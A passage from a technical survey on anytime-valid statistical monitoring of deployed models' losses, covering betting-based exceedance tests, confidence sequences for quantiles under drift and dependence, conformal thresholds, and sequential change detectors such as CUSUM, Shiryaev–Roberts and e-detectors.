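When both versions run at the same time, there is a much simpler test for one limit. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (Lindon and Malek, 2020) uses an example from Wald in which two guns fire at a target in gusty wind. The chance of a hit changes from shot to shot, but the wind affects both guns equally. The test ignores the misses and uses only which gun scored each hit. If the guns are equally accurate, each hit is equally likely to have come from either one, whatever the wind.

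The same idea works for exceedances. Suppose each case goes to the old or the new version at random with equal probability. If the new version exceeds c no more often than the old one, the next exceedance comes from the new version with probability at most one half. If the new version exceeds c twice as often, that probability is two thirds. The best bet then multiplies wealth by 4/3 when an exceedance comes from the new version and by 2/3 when it comes from the old one, and wealth reaches 20 after about 53 exceedances. If the old version exceeds c in 5% of cases and the new version in 10%, this takes about 700 cases, or 350 per version.

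The test needs no reference bound, so it can use the whole of α. The limit c can be any value fixed beforehand, not just a 95th percentile. If the operator accepts 20% more exceedances, the gambler bets against a probability of 1.2/2.2, or 54.5%. The test requires the company to know the traffic shares and keep them fixed. It also requires that outside conditions multiply both versions' rates by the same factor. The test can't compare a live system with one that is no longer running.

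Howard and Ramdas give a test for an operator who has no fixed c and wants to compare the quantiles themselves. The null hypothesis is that the new version's quantile is at most δ above the old one's. For each candidate x, one gambler uses the old version's losses to bet that x is above the old quantile, and another uses the new version's losses to bet that x + δ is below the new quantile. If the hypothesis holds and x is the true old quantile, neither bet is favourable, so the product of the two gamblers' wealth is a supermartingale. The test raises an alarm when the product is at least 1/α at every x simultaneously.

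In simulations of the two-sided version, the combined test needed about 25% fewer samples than waiting for two separate confidence intervals to stop overlapping. The advantage shrank at extreme quantiles, and the test needed slightly more samples for the 95th percentile of a very heavy-tailed distribution. Separate intervals need only one x that lies between them, while the combined test must rule out every x, which is harder where data are sparse. The combined test is not clearly worth the extra computation for the 95th percentile.

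### Later use in industry

*Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry* (2026) applies anytime-valid methods to a real canary test in which half of the devices got the new software. The loss was an out-of-memory crash, which can happen long after a device enters the test because a leak fills memory gradually. The confidence sequence showed an increase in crashes almost immediately.

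Lu and Oh (2026), in *CAQ*, study latency percentiles when each user sends several requests. Requests from one user tend to be fast or slow together, and treating them as independent makes the intervals too narrow. They simulated the 90th percentile with 5 to 15 requests per user and no true difference between versions. Intervals from Howard and Ramdas that ignored the grouping gave false alarms in 34% of runs, against a target of 5%. An interval that allowed for the grouping but was designed for a single look gave false alarms in 36% of runs when used repeatedly.

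Their own method counts users instead of requests. For each user, it records the number of requests and how many fell at or below the estimated quantile, then derives the margin from how much these pairs vary between users. The false-alarm rate was 1.2%. The guarantee is approximate because it holds in the limit of many users, and the method was slower to detect small differences. It is still a useful alternative to scoring each conversation by its worst reply because it targets the percentile of individual requests.

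Spotify's *Choosing a Sequential Testing Framework* explains why, instead of monitoring continuously, the company prefers group sequential tests, which spread the error allowance over a planned experiment. It recommends choosing a method based on whether data arrive in batches or as a stream, and whether the experiment's maximum sample size can be estimated. A release test often has a maximum sample size, but a monitor that runs for the life of a system does not.

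### A reference sample that keeps growing

The 1,920th loss is a valid bound because the operator computes it once. If the old version keeps running, or reviewers keep scoring the original test cases, the operator will want to recompute c as the reference sample grows, but recomputing a bound designed for one sample size is the same mistake as rechecking an ordinary interval.

The same problem arises in *conformal prediction*, which turns a model's output into a set of candidate answers that should miss the truth in at most, say, 5% of cases. The method scores how badly each past case fitted the model's output and includes every answer whose score is below a threshold. This threshold is in effect an upper bound on the 95th percentile of the scores. Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control*, point out that the standard threshold controls the miss rate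 only on average over many samples. With 500 past cases and a target of 10%, the true miss rate exceeds the target in 48% of samples. They also prove that, as with ordinary intervals, a safety margin that shrinks faster than √(log log n / n), where n is the number of past cases, eventually fails.

Their margin shrinks at exactly that rate, and the threshold is then valid at all sample sizes at once with a chosen probability. For a 5% target and an error probability of 0.025, c is the 1,938th smallest of 2,000 losses, compared with the 1,920th for a single computation. An unchanged system's losses exceed this c about 3.1% of the time, roughly as often as with a fixed reference sample of 500. At 10,000 losses, they exceed c 4.1% of the time, about the same as with a fixed sample of 2,000. An operator who needs no threshold before 2,000 losses can tune the margin to start there, which lowers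 c to the 1,929th smallest loss.

*Time-uniform conformal and PAC prediction* (Scharfstein and Kuchibhotla, 2026) extends conformal prediction to samples whose size is not fixed in advance. According to *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series* (2026), its threshold comes either from the confidence sequence of Howard and Ramdas or from a union bound over time. An operator who already uses that confidence sequence for the deployed losses can also compute it on the reference losses and use its upper end as the threshold.

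The exceedance test remains valid when c changes. The gambler bets on each deployed loss using the latest c, which depends only on reference losses that have already arrived. If every c is at or above the true reference percentile and the system hasn't become worse, no bet has a positive expected gain, and the wealth reaches 40 with probability at most 2.5%. The operator may also use the lowest c so far, since all the bounds hold simultaneously.

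The reference sample must not include losses from the system under test. If the operator adds each month's deployed losses to it, a slow deterioration raises the limit along with the losses, and the alarm may never go off. New losses from the old version are safe to add only while it faces the same kind of cases as before. If the cases are getting harder, running the two versions side by side gives a better comparison.

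## What the bounds mean when losses drift or depend on the past

Most of the guarantees so far assume that losses are independent draws from one distribution. Deployed systems rarely produce such losses, because users return, traffic changes with the day of the week, and developers update the software. The proofs use this assumption in different ways, so some results hold without it.

Howard and Ramdas assume that losses are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Their interval for Q(0.95) needs this assumption because it treats whether each loss exceeds Q(0.95) as a flip of the same coin. Their constant-width band also needs it, because the inequalities of James and of Dvoretzky, Kiefer and Wolfowitz apply to such draws.

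The reference bound assumes that losses are independent, because it counts them with a binomial distribution. Suppose the 2,000 reference losses come from 400 independent conversations of five replies each, and all five replies in a conversation have the same loss. The count of losses below the true 95th percentile then has a standard deviation of 21.8 instead of 9.7. The chance that the 1,920th smallest loss lies below the true percentile rises from 2% to about 21%, and the operator would need to use the 1,941st to bring it back to about 2%.

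The exceedance test requires only that each loss exceed c with probability at most 5%, given everything the gambler knew when she bet on it, so the losses need not be independent or identically distributed.

### Two hypotheses about a fixed limit

Let θ(i) be the probability that loss i exceeds c, given the losses before it, and let θ̄(t) be the average of θ(1), …, θ(t). If the losses are independent draws from one distribution, all of these numbers are equal. Once the losses drift, "Q(0.95) is at most c" can mean either of two things:

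- Under the *case-by-case hypothesis*, θ(i) is at most 0.05 for every i.
- Under the *running-average hypothesis*, θ̄(t) is at most 0.05 at every time t.

The betting test was built on the case-by-case hypothesis, which is stricter because numbers that are all at most 0.05 also average at most 0.05. *Power comparison of sequential testing by betting procedures* (2025) proves the general form for bounded data, that the wealth is a supermartingale whenever each observation's mean given the past is at most the tolerated value, however the gambler changes her bets, as long as they are nonnegative.

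But an operator may learn little from rejecting the case-by-case hypothesis. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2021) gives the example of a forecaster who is slightly better than a rival every Sunday and much worse on the other six days. A good test of the claim that this forecaster is never better than the rival will reject it, although the rival is better overall.

The same can happen with exceedances. Suppose a system handles 100 cases a day, and 10% of cases exceed c on Mondays but only 3% on other days, so the weekly rate is 4%. If monitoring starts on a Tuesday, the running average never goes above 4%. A gambler who makes the doubling bet only on Mondays typically reaches a wealth of 20 during the second Monday, after about 145 Monday cases. Her alarm is correct for Mondays but wrong for the system as a whole. A gambler who makes the doubling bet on every case loses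 nearly all her money within the first week.

### Why constant bets are valid for the running average

A constant bet gives a valid test of the running-average hypothesis, and the proof takes one application of Jensen's inequality. Let λ be fixed between 0 and 20. Given the past, the expected value of the factor by which loss i multiplies the wealth is 1 + λ(θ(i) − 0.05). Divide the wealth by the product of these expected factors:

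N(t) = W(t) / [ (1 + λ(θ(1) − 0.05)) × … × (1 + λ(θ(t) − 0.05)) ].

Nobody can compute N(t), because the θ(i) are unknown. But each step now multiplies it by a factor whose expected value, given the past, is 1, so N(t) is a martingale that starts at 1, however the losses drift or depend on one another.

The logarithm is a concave function, so by Jensen's inequality the average of several logarithms is at most the logarithm of the average:

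(1/t) × Σ log(1 + λ(θ(i) − 0.05)) ≤ log(1 + λ(θ̄(t) − 0.05)).

If θ̄(t) is at most 0.05, the right-hand side is at most 0. The product in the denominator is then at most 1, so W(t) is at most N(t). By Ville's inequality, the probability that N(t) ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, so the probability of ever raising an alarm while the running average is within the limit is also at most 5%.

For example, if two losses have exceedance probabilities of 2% and 8%, the average is 5%. With the doubling bet, the gambler's expected factors are 0.968 and 1.032. Their product is 0.999, because the expected gain on the riskier loss is slightly too small to make up for the expected decline on the safer one.

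The proof fails if λ changes from loss to loss, because the average of λ(i) × (θ(i) − 0.05) can then be positive even when the average of θ(i) − 0.05 is not, and the Monday gambler exploits this.

The wealth from a constant bet is no longer a supermartingale under the running-average hypothesis, since it is expected to grow while θ(i) is above 5%. It is still an e-process. A process is an e-process exactly when, for each distribution in the hypothesis, it is bounded above by some supermartingale starting at 1 (*Betting on Bets*, 2026). Here, N(t) is that supermartingale.

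The result also holds for mixtures of constant bets, because each account's wealth stays below its own N(t) and the weighted sum of these martingales is also a martingale. The same argument applies to the clearance bet. For bounded scores, Choe and Ramdas give an e-process that keeps λ constant and adapts only to the observed variance, which often makes it much more sensitive.

This is another reason to prefer a mixture of four or five constant bets to a running estimate of the best bet. An alarm from the mixture rejects both hypotheses and means that the average risk up to that day was above 5%. The operator should record the date, because the running average may later fall back below the limit. A team that has promised to meet the limit on every day of the week needs adaptive bets, or a separate test for each day.

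The running average also reacts slowly. If the exceedance rate is 2% for 1,000 cases and then jumps to 10%, θ̄(t) takes another 600 cases to reach 5%. The usual remedy is to restart the wealth, which changes the guarantee.

### A quantile that moves

An interval needs a target, and with drifting losses there is no single Q(0.95) to aim at. Nor can anyone estimate the distribution behind one particular loss, since it produces only one observation. The usual target is therefore the *running-average distribution*. If F_i(v) is the probability that loss i is at most v given the past, this is

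F̄_t(v) = (1/t) × (F_1(v) + … + F_t(v)).

Its 0.95-quantile is at most c exactly when θ̄(t) is at most 5%, so it matches the hypothesis that constant bets test.

This quantile is not the average of the individual quantiles. Suppose the first 1,000 correction times are spread evenly between 0 and 10 minutes, so their 95th percentile is 9.5 minutes. The system then gets worse, and later times are spread evenly between 0 and 40 minutes, so their 95th percentile is 38 minutes.

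| Cases since the change | Average of the quantiles | 0.95-quantile of the running-average distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10.1 minutes | 9.6 minutes |
| 100 | 12.1 | 18.0 |
| 1,000 | 23.8 | 36.0 |

After 20 bad cases, there are too few long times from the new regime to move the 95th percentile much, but after 100, nearly all the cases in the top 5% come from the new regime.

The interval of Howard and Ramdas does not carry over to this target. Its proof follows a single gambler who bets against the true quantile for the whole period, and her wealth has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. When the quantile moves, the relevant gambler changes, and the new one may already be rich. *Time-uniform confidence bands for the CDF under nonstationarity* (Mineiro and Howard, 2023) points out that the quantile at time t depends on losses that have not yet arrived, so nobody can bet on it from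 the start. The paper instead bounds F̄_t(v) at fixed values of v, where the concavity argument applies.

The running intersection fails for a similar reason, since intervals from different times now have different targets. Hultberg and colleagues replace it with a method that still uses old bounds but gradually loosens them. Each new loss increases t × F̄_t(v) by between 0 and 1, so it can change F̄_t(v) only slightly. If F̄_t(v) is at least 0.90 after 1,000 losses, it is at least 0.891 after 1,010, whatever happened in between.

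### Why no band can always shrink

With independent losses, a band for the whole distribution function gets narrower as data accumulate. With dependent losses, no valid band can promise this.

An adversary who sees each loss before choosing the next distribution could start with two equally likely values, 10 and 20 minutes. If the loss is 10, she picks the next two values between 10 and 20. If it is 20, she picks them between 20 and a higher ceiling, say 40. She keeps choosing values in the gap just above the latest loss.

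After 1,000 losses, every loss so far is below any value v in the remaining gap, so the sample share below v is 100%. But about half the time, the loss was the lower of its two possible values and v lies between them, so the probability of a loss below v was 50%. The rest of the time, both values were below v and the probability was 100%. F̄_t(v), the average of these probabilities, is therefore about 75%, and the difference stays near 25 points however many losses arrive.

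No statistical method can avoid this. The same 1,000 losses could have come from a stream in which every loss was certain in advance, and for that stream F̄_t(v) is exactly 100%. A band that is valid for every stream has to contain both numbers, so it is at least 25 points wide.

Mineiro and Howard credit the general result to Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari (2015). In this theory, the *Littlestone dimension* is the measure of how hard a family of yes-or-no questions is. *On Learnability under General Stochastic Processes* (2020) defines it as the depth of the largest complete binary tree of examples on which the family can produce every pattern of answers. The dimension is infinite for questions of the form "is the loss at most v?", because there is always another value between any two.

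The impossibility result doesn't apply when losses can take only a few values. If an operator records losses in whole minutes up to an hour, only about 60 values of v matter. A separate confidence sequence for each, at level α/60, is valid under any dependence, and its width shrinks to zero. The correction adds ln 60, or about 4.1, to the logarithm of the wealth threshold. The impossibility result also doesn't affect the test of a single fixed limit c.

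### Bands that are valid under any dependence

Mineiro and Howard call their design principle "always valid and sometimes trivial". Their band has the chosen probability of containing F̄_t(v) for all t and v at once, but it may never become narrow on a hard stream.

For losses between 0 and 1, the method uses grids of 2 points, then 4, then 8 and so on, and keeps a confidence sequence at every grid point. Each point at level d gets a share of α proportional to 1/4^d. The upper bound at the nearest grid point at or above v is also an upper bound on F̄_t(v), because F̄_t never decreases as v rises. The method computes this bound on finer and finer grids until no observed loss lies between v and the grid point, then uses the lowest bound found.

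In their worked example, 5,000 losses fall equally on the values 0, 1/7, 2/7, 3/7 and 6/7, and α is 0.05. For v = 5/14, the first grid gives the point 1/2. 80% of the losses are below it, so the bound is 0.822. The second grid gives 1/2 again. The third gives 3/8, which has 60% of the losses below it, and the bound drops to 0.633. The search ends there because no losses lie between 5/14 and 3/8.

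In one simulation, each loss depends strongly on the earlier ones, so some runs drift towards 0 and others towards 1. The bands after 1,000 losses covered the running-average distribution in both runs shown.

The band's width depends on the units, which is a weakness. If response times are about 2 seconds and the scale runs to an hour, all the losses lie in the lowest thousandth of the scale. The grid then needs about ten levels to separate them, which adds 13.9 to the logarithm of the wealth threshold. Mineiro and Howard guessed that a band without this defect might exist.

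Hultberg and colleagues constructed such a band in October 2026, without a preset grid. Each new loss falls into a gap between earlier losses and splits it. The *cell* of a value v is the gap that currently contains it. The band's penalty at v grows only when a loss splits v's cell, and each split adds ln 2, or about 0.69, on the logarithmic scale. The number of these splits is v's *search depth*, the number of comparisons needed to locate v among the losses in their order of arrival.

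For independent draws from a continuous distribution, the depth grows logarithmically. At the 95th percentile of 1,000 losses it averages about 12, which gives a penalty of 8.3. Under the variance-adaptive formula, the band there typically runs from 0.894 to 0.981, a width of 8.6 percentage points. At 10,000 losses it runs from 0.935 to 0.963. After 1,000 losses, the interval for the 95th percentile extends from about the 902nd smallest loss to the 988th, compared with the 909th to the 983rd for the coin-betting band. Allowing for arbitrary drift therefore widens the interval only a little when no drift occurs.

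The band of Hultberg and colleagues depends only on how the losses rank by size, so it is the same in seconds, hours or log-seconds, provided the scale stays fixed over time. To show this, they applied increasing transformations to the same 10,000 random draws and compared their band with the older band of Mineiro and Howard. At a given quantile level, the Hultberg band did not change, while the older one widened as the data became more concentrated.

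Ties also help, because a loss equal to an earlier one splits no cell. The correction times have only 11 distinct values, so no cell can split more than 11 times. For the 1,000 correction times, the band again gives 12 to 40 minutes for the 95th percentile.

A steady upward trend is the worst case. If every loss is larger than all the earlier ones, each new loss splits the cell of any value just ahead of the trend, and the band is uninformative there. Slow deterioration follows this pattern and causes harm in the upper tail. An operator with a fixed limit c should therefore use the mixture of constant bets to raise alarms and the band to explore the distribution afterwards. It is an open question whether any band this general can match the faster rate available for independent losses.

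### Clustered users and repeated prompts

The theorems still hold for clustered losses, but they may bound a different quantity from the one the operator cares about. In the earlier example, all five of the assistant's replies are bad in one conversation out of twenty. If the first conversation is a bad one, θ(i) is 5% for its first reply and 100% for the other four, so θ̄(5) is 81%, although only 5% of replies exceed the limit overall. An alarm then correctly indicates that θ̄ is high but wrongly suggests that the system's overall rate is high.

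With the doubling bet, the chance of such an alarm at some point is about 40%, instead of at most 5%. Lu and Oh's simulation of grouped requests showed the same effect for intervals.

Scoring each conversation by its worst reply avoids counting related replies as separate evidence, but the percentile then describes worst replies instead of individual ones. To keep the percentile of individual replies, an operator can bet on Z, the share of replies in a conversation whose loss exceeds c, and multiply the wealth by 1 + λ(Z − 0.05) after each conversation. A conversation with five bad replies then doubles the wealth once instead of five times. Each conversation counts equally, so long conversations have less influence than in a plain count of replies.

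If a program resends a failed request five times and gets the same bad output each time, the monitor records five more exceedances for the same fault. The operator should remove repeated prompts using a rule that is fixed in advance and doesn't depend on the loss, such as keeping the first occurrence of each prompt per day. The limit then applies to distinct prompts.

Overlapping forecast periods are a less obvious source of dependence between losses. If a system predicts the next 96 hours every hour, consecutive forecasts share 95 of their 96 target values, so one unusual day raises dozens of losses in a row. Scoring only every 96th forecast removes the overlap but leaves about 540 of 52,000 losses.

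### Alarms on every real stream

Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, measured how such dependence affects a monitor in use. They corrected the forecasts of three pretrained models online, mainly with a Kalman filter, a standard method for updating estimates as data arrive. The models forecast five public data streams, including weather, electricity use and road traffic, over test periods of 12,922 to 52,117 steps.

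Han and Qu's monitor bets against *exchangeability*, the hypothesis that every ordering of the data is equally likely. It ranks each new error score among the previous 250, and its wealth grows when scores are unusually extreme. When its wealth reaches 20, it raises an alarm, resets its wealth, and makes the filter adapt faster. They fixed the design and the criteria for success before running anything.

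The experiment ran three versions of the monitored system on every combination of stream, model and random seed, 135 runs in all, without adding any faults to the data. If the scores had been exchangeable, at most about 7 runs should have had an alarm, but all 135 did. Each run had between 18 and 1,340 alarms, and the median first alarm came at step 460.

Han and Qu ruled out a fault in the monitor's code by running it on independent synthetic scores, where it raised an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs. They then ran the complete system on synthetic data with no drift, only a smooth pattern plus independent noise, and it raised an alarm within 67 steps in all 60 runs. The system's scores were therefore not exchangeable even without drift in the data, though the experiment does not show which part of the system was responsible. They also applied two other change detectors to the saved results,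 and these raised alarms in all 135 runs, even at thresholds of 100,000.

These alarms were technically correct, since the scores were not exchangeable, but they were useless as signals of harmful change, and responding to them increased the filter's error. In one difficult stretch of the weather stream, repeated alarms kept the filter in its fast-adapting state. With one model, its error at the worst step was about 12 times that of the same filter without a monitor. With the other two models, the error grew past the study's cut-off in all six runs. Han and Qu traced this to one part of the response, a partial reset of the filter's uncertainty estimate.

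This evidence comes from a single design, which tested a hypothesis much stricter than a loss limit. Feedback from the monitor's own interventions does not by itself invalidate an exceedance test. If the operator adds human review whenever the wealth passes 5, later losses depend on earlier ones, but θ(i) already accounts for the past. The false-alarm guarantee holds as long as every loss still has at most a 5% chance of exceeding c.

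The guarantee can fail when outcomes feed back into the limit. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026), which monitors a question-answering system that looks up documents, broke the conditions of its own guarantee one at a time in simulations. A monitor whose tolerated error rate was set after the outcome was known raised false alarms in 15% of runs, when only 5% were allowed. Another design recertified the system after each of 100 updates, using the full 5% every time, and had a 99% probability of producing a false alarm or a failed certificate.

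### Replaying past streams before use

An operator can discover most of these problems before deployment by running the monitor on past losses, in their original order, from a period that the operator has independent reasons to consider acceptable. The operator fixes c, the bets, the unit of observation and α, and then starts a fresh monitor at the beginning of each month. With 24 months and α = 0.05, the operator should expect at most 1.2 alarms. Five or more would occur by chance only about 0.6% of the time.

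If there are too many alarms, the operator should shuffle the losses and run the monitor again. Shuffling keeps every value but removes drift and dependence. If the alarms disappear, they came from the order of the losses, which points to clusters, repeats or seasons. If they remain, either c is too low for the old system or the code has a mistake. The operator can also add faults on purpose, for example by replacing one loss in twenty with a value above c, to see how long the alarm takes.

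Han and Qu recommend that anyone who reports an anytime-valid monitor also publish its alarm counts on clean data and a control run, as long as the deployment will last, of the deployed code on data that satisfy the hypothesis. They could repeat their experiments exactly because they had stored the models' forecasts. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* similarly computed a language model's scores once and fed them through the monitor afterwards.

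A replay also has to deliver each loss when the real system would receive it, because delivering losses earlier can make results look better or worse than they would be in deployment. In Han and Qu's main experiments, the filter learned the full outcome of each 96-step forecast immediately, which no real system could. When Han and Qu delayed the outcomes by 96 steps, none of the nine weather runs with the full monitor diverged, but the final errors were still higher than without a monitor.

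Han and Qu could test the monitor's interventions offline because the weather does not depend on the forecast. If an alarm switches a chatbot to a more cautious model, users will write different messages, which the old record does not contain. Replaying the record can still test the alarms in such systems, but only a limited live trial can test the effects of the intervention.

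## Detecting a change that comes long after deployment

A monitor that counts every loss since deployment can be very slow to detect that a good system has gone bad, because thousands of earlier acceptable losses outweigh the new ones. Restarting the test repeatedly shortens this delay, but it usually replaces a limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm with a limit on how often false alarms occur.

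### How a long safe history delays the alarm

Suppose that exactly 5% of a system's first 10,000 losses exceed c, and that the exceedance rate then doubles to 10%. While the rate is 5%, the doubling bet changes the logarithm of the wealth by an average of

0.05 × 0.693 − 0.95 × 0.0541 = −0.0167

per loss, and after 10,000 losses it is about −167. After the change it grows by 0.0207 per loss. It has to recover the 167 and then gain another 3.00 to reach a wealth of 20, which takes 170/0.0207, or about 8,200, losses. A gambler who started on the day of the change would need 145.

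A confidence sequence computed from all the losses also detects the change late. When n losses have arrived since the change, the share of exceedances among all the losses is expected to exceed 5% by 0.05n/(10,000 + n). The stitched interval triggers an alarm when this excess reaches the interval's margin, which happens after about 2,250 losses, when both are about 0.92 percentage points. The beta-binomial interval tuned to 1,000 losses triggers an alarm after about 1,600.

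Detection takes longer when fewer of the losses before the change exceeded c. If only 2% of the first 10,000 losses had exceeded c, the constant bet would need about 19,000 further losses to detect the change.

Shekhar and Ramdas (2023), in *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences*, analyse a detector that raises an alarm when the intersection of the sets in one confidence sequence becomes empty, as described earlier. Its detection delay grows roughly in proportion to the length of the history when the history is short, and to the square root of that length when it is long.

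### A new gambler for every loss

Nobody knows in advance when a change will come, so no single starting time is right. The solution is to let a new gambler with 1 unit of money join before every loss. All the gamblers make the same bet, so each loss multiplies everyone's money by the same factor L(t), which is 2 or 0.947 for the doubling bet. The operator can then follow the money in one of two ways:

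- *CUSUM*, short for cumulative sum, follows the richest gambler: M(t) = L(t) × max(M(t − 1), 1).
- *Shiryaev–Roberts* follows the total money of all the gamblers: M(t) = L(t) × (M(t − 1) + 1).

Both start at M(0) = 0, and each needs only one stored number. E. S. Page published CUSUM in 1954, and Albert Shiryaev and S. W. Roberts independently developed the second method, which is named after them. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) explain in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* why such methods work. The logarithm of a gambler's money drifts down before a change and up afterwards, so the useful evidence is the rise since the lowest point. In the example, the first gambler has e^−167 units left when the change comes, but the gambler who joins at that moment has a full unit.

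*E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2023) extends these methods from fully specified distributions to any hypothesis that can be tested by betting. An *e-detector* is a nonnegative process M that starts at 0 and, when there is no change, has an expected value at any stopping time τ of at most the expected value of τ. Its expected value can therefore grow by 1 with each loss, whereas an e-process's must stay at or below 1.

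The total money of the gamblers satisfies this definition. Each gambler brings 1 unit and gains nothing on average before the change, so the expected total at time τ is at most the expected number of gamblers who have joined, which is the expected value of τ. CUSUM is the richest gambler's money, which never exceeds the total, so it is an e-detector too.

The *average run length* is the expected time to the first false alarm if no change ever occurs. Suppose the operator raises an alarm at the first time N when M(N) is at least 1/α. Then

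E[N] ≥ E[M(N)] ≥ 1/α.

The first inequality follows from the definition of an e-detector, and the second holds because M is at least 1/α at the alarm. If there is a chance that the alarm never comes, E[N] is infinite and the claim still holds.

With a threshold of 1,000, the gambler who joins at the change is expected to reach it after 6.91/0.0207, or about 330, losses. Both methods raise the alarm no later than when that gambler reaches the threshold, however long the safe history was.

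Once the Shiryaev–Roberts total passes 18, it cannot fall back below 18, because 0.947 × (18 + 1) is 18. This gives it a head start when the change comes, and it typically reaches 1,000 within about 190 losses of the change. But if the true rate is exactly 5%, its first false alarm comes after 1,000 to 2,000 losses on average, compared with roughly 80,000 for CUSUM at the same threshold.

The general threshold of 1/α is therefore far too strict for CUSUM in this case. Shin and colleagues recommend Shiryaev–Roberts when normal behaviour cannot be simulated. For a loss limit and a constant bet, it is easy to simulate with a coin that comes up 1 with probability 5%. This coin represents the worst acceptable system, and any safer system raises alarms later. A CUSUM threshold of roughly 130 is then enough for an average run length of about 10,000.

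If the new exceedance rate is unknown, the operator can run several detectors with different bet sizes and average them, since an average of e-detectors is also an e-detector. With three equally weighted detectors, the one tuned to a 10% rate has to reach 3,000 instead of 1,000 to raise an alarm on its own, which takes about 390 losses.

### What restarting does to the hypothesis

A constant bet held since deployment tests whether the running average stays within the limit. If a new gambler joins before every loss, the test is whether the average stays within the limit over every stretch of losses, including a stretch of one. This is the case-by-case hypothesis, so a restarted detector may raise alarms about fluctuations that the operator considers harmless.

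In the earlier example of a system that does worse on Mondays, a CUSUM threshold of 1,000 would raise an alarm on at least one Monday in fifty, although the weekly rate is only 4%. The operator can avoid this by adding one new gambler each Tuesday, because the running average starting from any Tuesday stays within the limit. A threshold of 1,000 then gives an average run length of at least 1,000 weeks.

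### A bounded chance or a bounded frequency of false alarms

Any method that restarts with equal weight for each gambler and a constant threshold may eventually raise a false alarm even if the system never changes. An operator who wants to keep the lifetime false-alarm probability at 5% can still use restarts if later gamblers start with less money. Shin and colleagues note that the gamblers' total wealth is an e-process if their starting amounts sum to at most 1.

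One choice is to start the gambler who joins at loss j with 1/(j(j + 1)) of a unit, as Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025) do in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*. The gambler who joins after 10,000 losses then starts with about a hundred-millionth of a unit. She needs about 1,040 losses to bring the total to 20, still far fewer than 8,200.

The table compares the methods for a rate that doubles from 5% to 10%. The methods in the first five rows keep the probability of ever raising a false alarm at or below 5%.

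| Method | Losses to alarm, change after 10,000 | Losses to alarm, change after 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling bet, never restarted | 8,200 | 809,000 |
| Three-bet mixture, never restarted | 2,600 | 234,000 |
| Stitched interval | 2,250 | 20,000 |
| Beta-binomial interval, m = 1,000 | 1,600 | 17,000 |
| Restarts with shrinking amounts | 1,040 | 1,480 |
| Restarts, threshold 200,000 | 590 | 590 |
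| Restarts, threshold 1,000 | 330 | 330 |

A lifetime limit suits an operator who will withdraw the system at the first alarm or must report every alarm to a regulator, while a bounded frequency suits a team that investigates each alarm and carries on. Lowering the frequency adds little delay, since each tenfold increase in the threshold adds only about 110 losses. With 100 cases a day, a threshold of 36,500 gives at most one false alarm a year on average and a delay of about 510 losses.

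A guarantee on the average run length alone is weak because it allows frequent early false alarms. Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, gives the example of a rule that raises an alarm at the first observation with probability one half and otherwise at the seventh. Its average run length is 4, as required, but half of its false alarms come immediately. E-detectors exclude such rules because, with threshold b, the probability of a false alarm within the first t losses is at most t/b. A threshold of 200,000 therefore gives at most a 5% chance of a false alarm in the first 10,000 losses. If the operator uses the data to decide when to stop monitoring, the same bound holds with the expected stopping time in place of t.

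Ramdas also proves the converse. Any alarm rule that meets this bound at every stopping time is equivalent to some e-detector crossing a threshold, so an operator who wants this guarantee need only consider e-detectors. Rules that control only the average run length can react faster at the start. In an example with normal data and an average run length of 100, one such rule detects an immediate shift at the first observation 39% of the time, compared with at most 9% for any e-detector. However, that rule's worst-case average delay is 11.5 observations, compared with 10.8 for a simple rule that satisfies the stronger bound.

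### When nobody knows the normal level

The detectors described so far need a limit c. An operator without one may still want to know whether Q(0.95) has moved, and can use the early part of the stream as the reference. Shekhar and Ramdas do this by computing two confidence sequences. The forward one uses the losses in order of arrival. The *backward confidence sequence* starts from the latest loss and works back in time, and the operator recomputes it after each new loss. Soon after a change, the backward intervals that use only recent losses settle around the new quantile, while the forward intervals from before the change still surround the old one. The operator raises an alarm when some forward interval and some backward interval do not overlap.

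The average run length is at least 1/(2α) − 3/2. Shekhar and Ramdas also bound the average delay, given that the forward intervals contained the old quantile until the change. This bound does not increase with the length of the history.

The method works for any quantity that has a confidence sequence. Shekhar and Ramdas used the constant-width band of Howard and Ramdas to detect changes anywhere in the distribution function. To monitor a single quantile, the operator uses the interval for that quantile both forward and backward in time.

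Reading the losses backwards generally requires them to be independent. In *Reducing sequential change detection to sequential estimation*, Shekhar and Ramdas (2023) remove this requirement by starting a new forward confidence sequence at every loss and raising an alarm when no value lies in all of them. The lower bound on the average run length rises to 1/α, and the delay guarantee stays the same.

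The running example uses α = 0.001 and beta-binomial intervals tuned to 1,000 losses. After 10,000 normal losses, the upper end of the first interval is a value that about 4.1% of normal losses exceed. If the rate of exceeding every high value doubles, about 8.2% of the new losses exceed that upper end. A confidence sequence that starts at the change rises above it after about 1,000 losses. The delay is therefore about three times as long as it would be if the limit and the new rate were known.

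A short history of normal losses can make a change impossible to detect. After 1,000 normal losses, the first interval extends to a value that 2.4% of normal losses exceed. If a change doubles that share to 4.8%, the new 95th percentile still lies inside the first interval, so the two intervals will typically never separate.

Saha and Ramdas (2026) show in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* that any method with a lifetime limit on false alarms may never detect a change if it has to learn the normal level from the stream. Suppose the exceedance rate doubles from 5% to 10% after 50 losses. By their bound, a detector with a 5% lifetime limit has at most about a 51% chance of ever detecting the change, because the stream looks nearly the same as one that was at 10% from the beginning.

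Their own detector keeps one Shiryaev–Roberts total for each candidate pre-change distribution and raises an alarm when the smallest total crosses the threshold. If nothing has changed, one of the candidates is the true distribution. The smallest total is at most that candidate's total, so the smallest total is an e-detector.

Saha and Ramdas compared this detector with the repeated forward confidence sequences on normal data whose mean shifted after 500 observations. Both had an average run length of at least 1,000, and each average covers 4,000 runs:

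| Shift, in standard deviations | Smallest-total detector | Repeated confidence sequences | First-order theoretical benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.3 | 28.5 | 13.8 |
| 1.5 | 8.1 | 10.9 | 6.1 |
| 2 | 5.2 | 6.3 | 3.5 |

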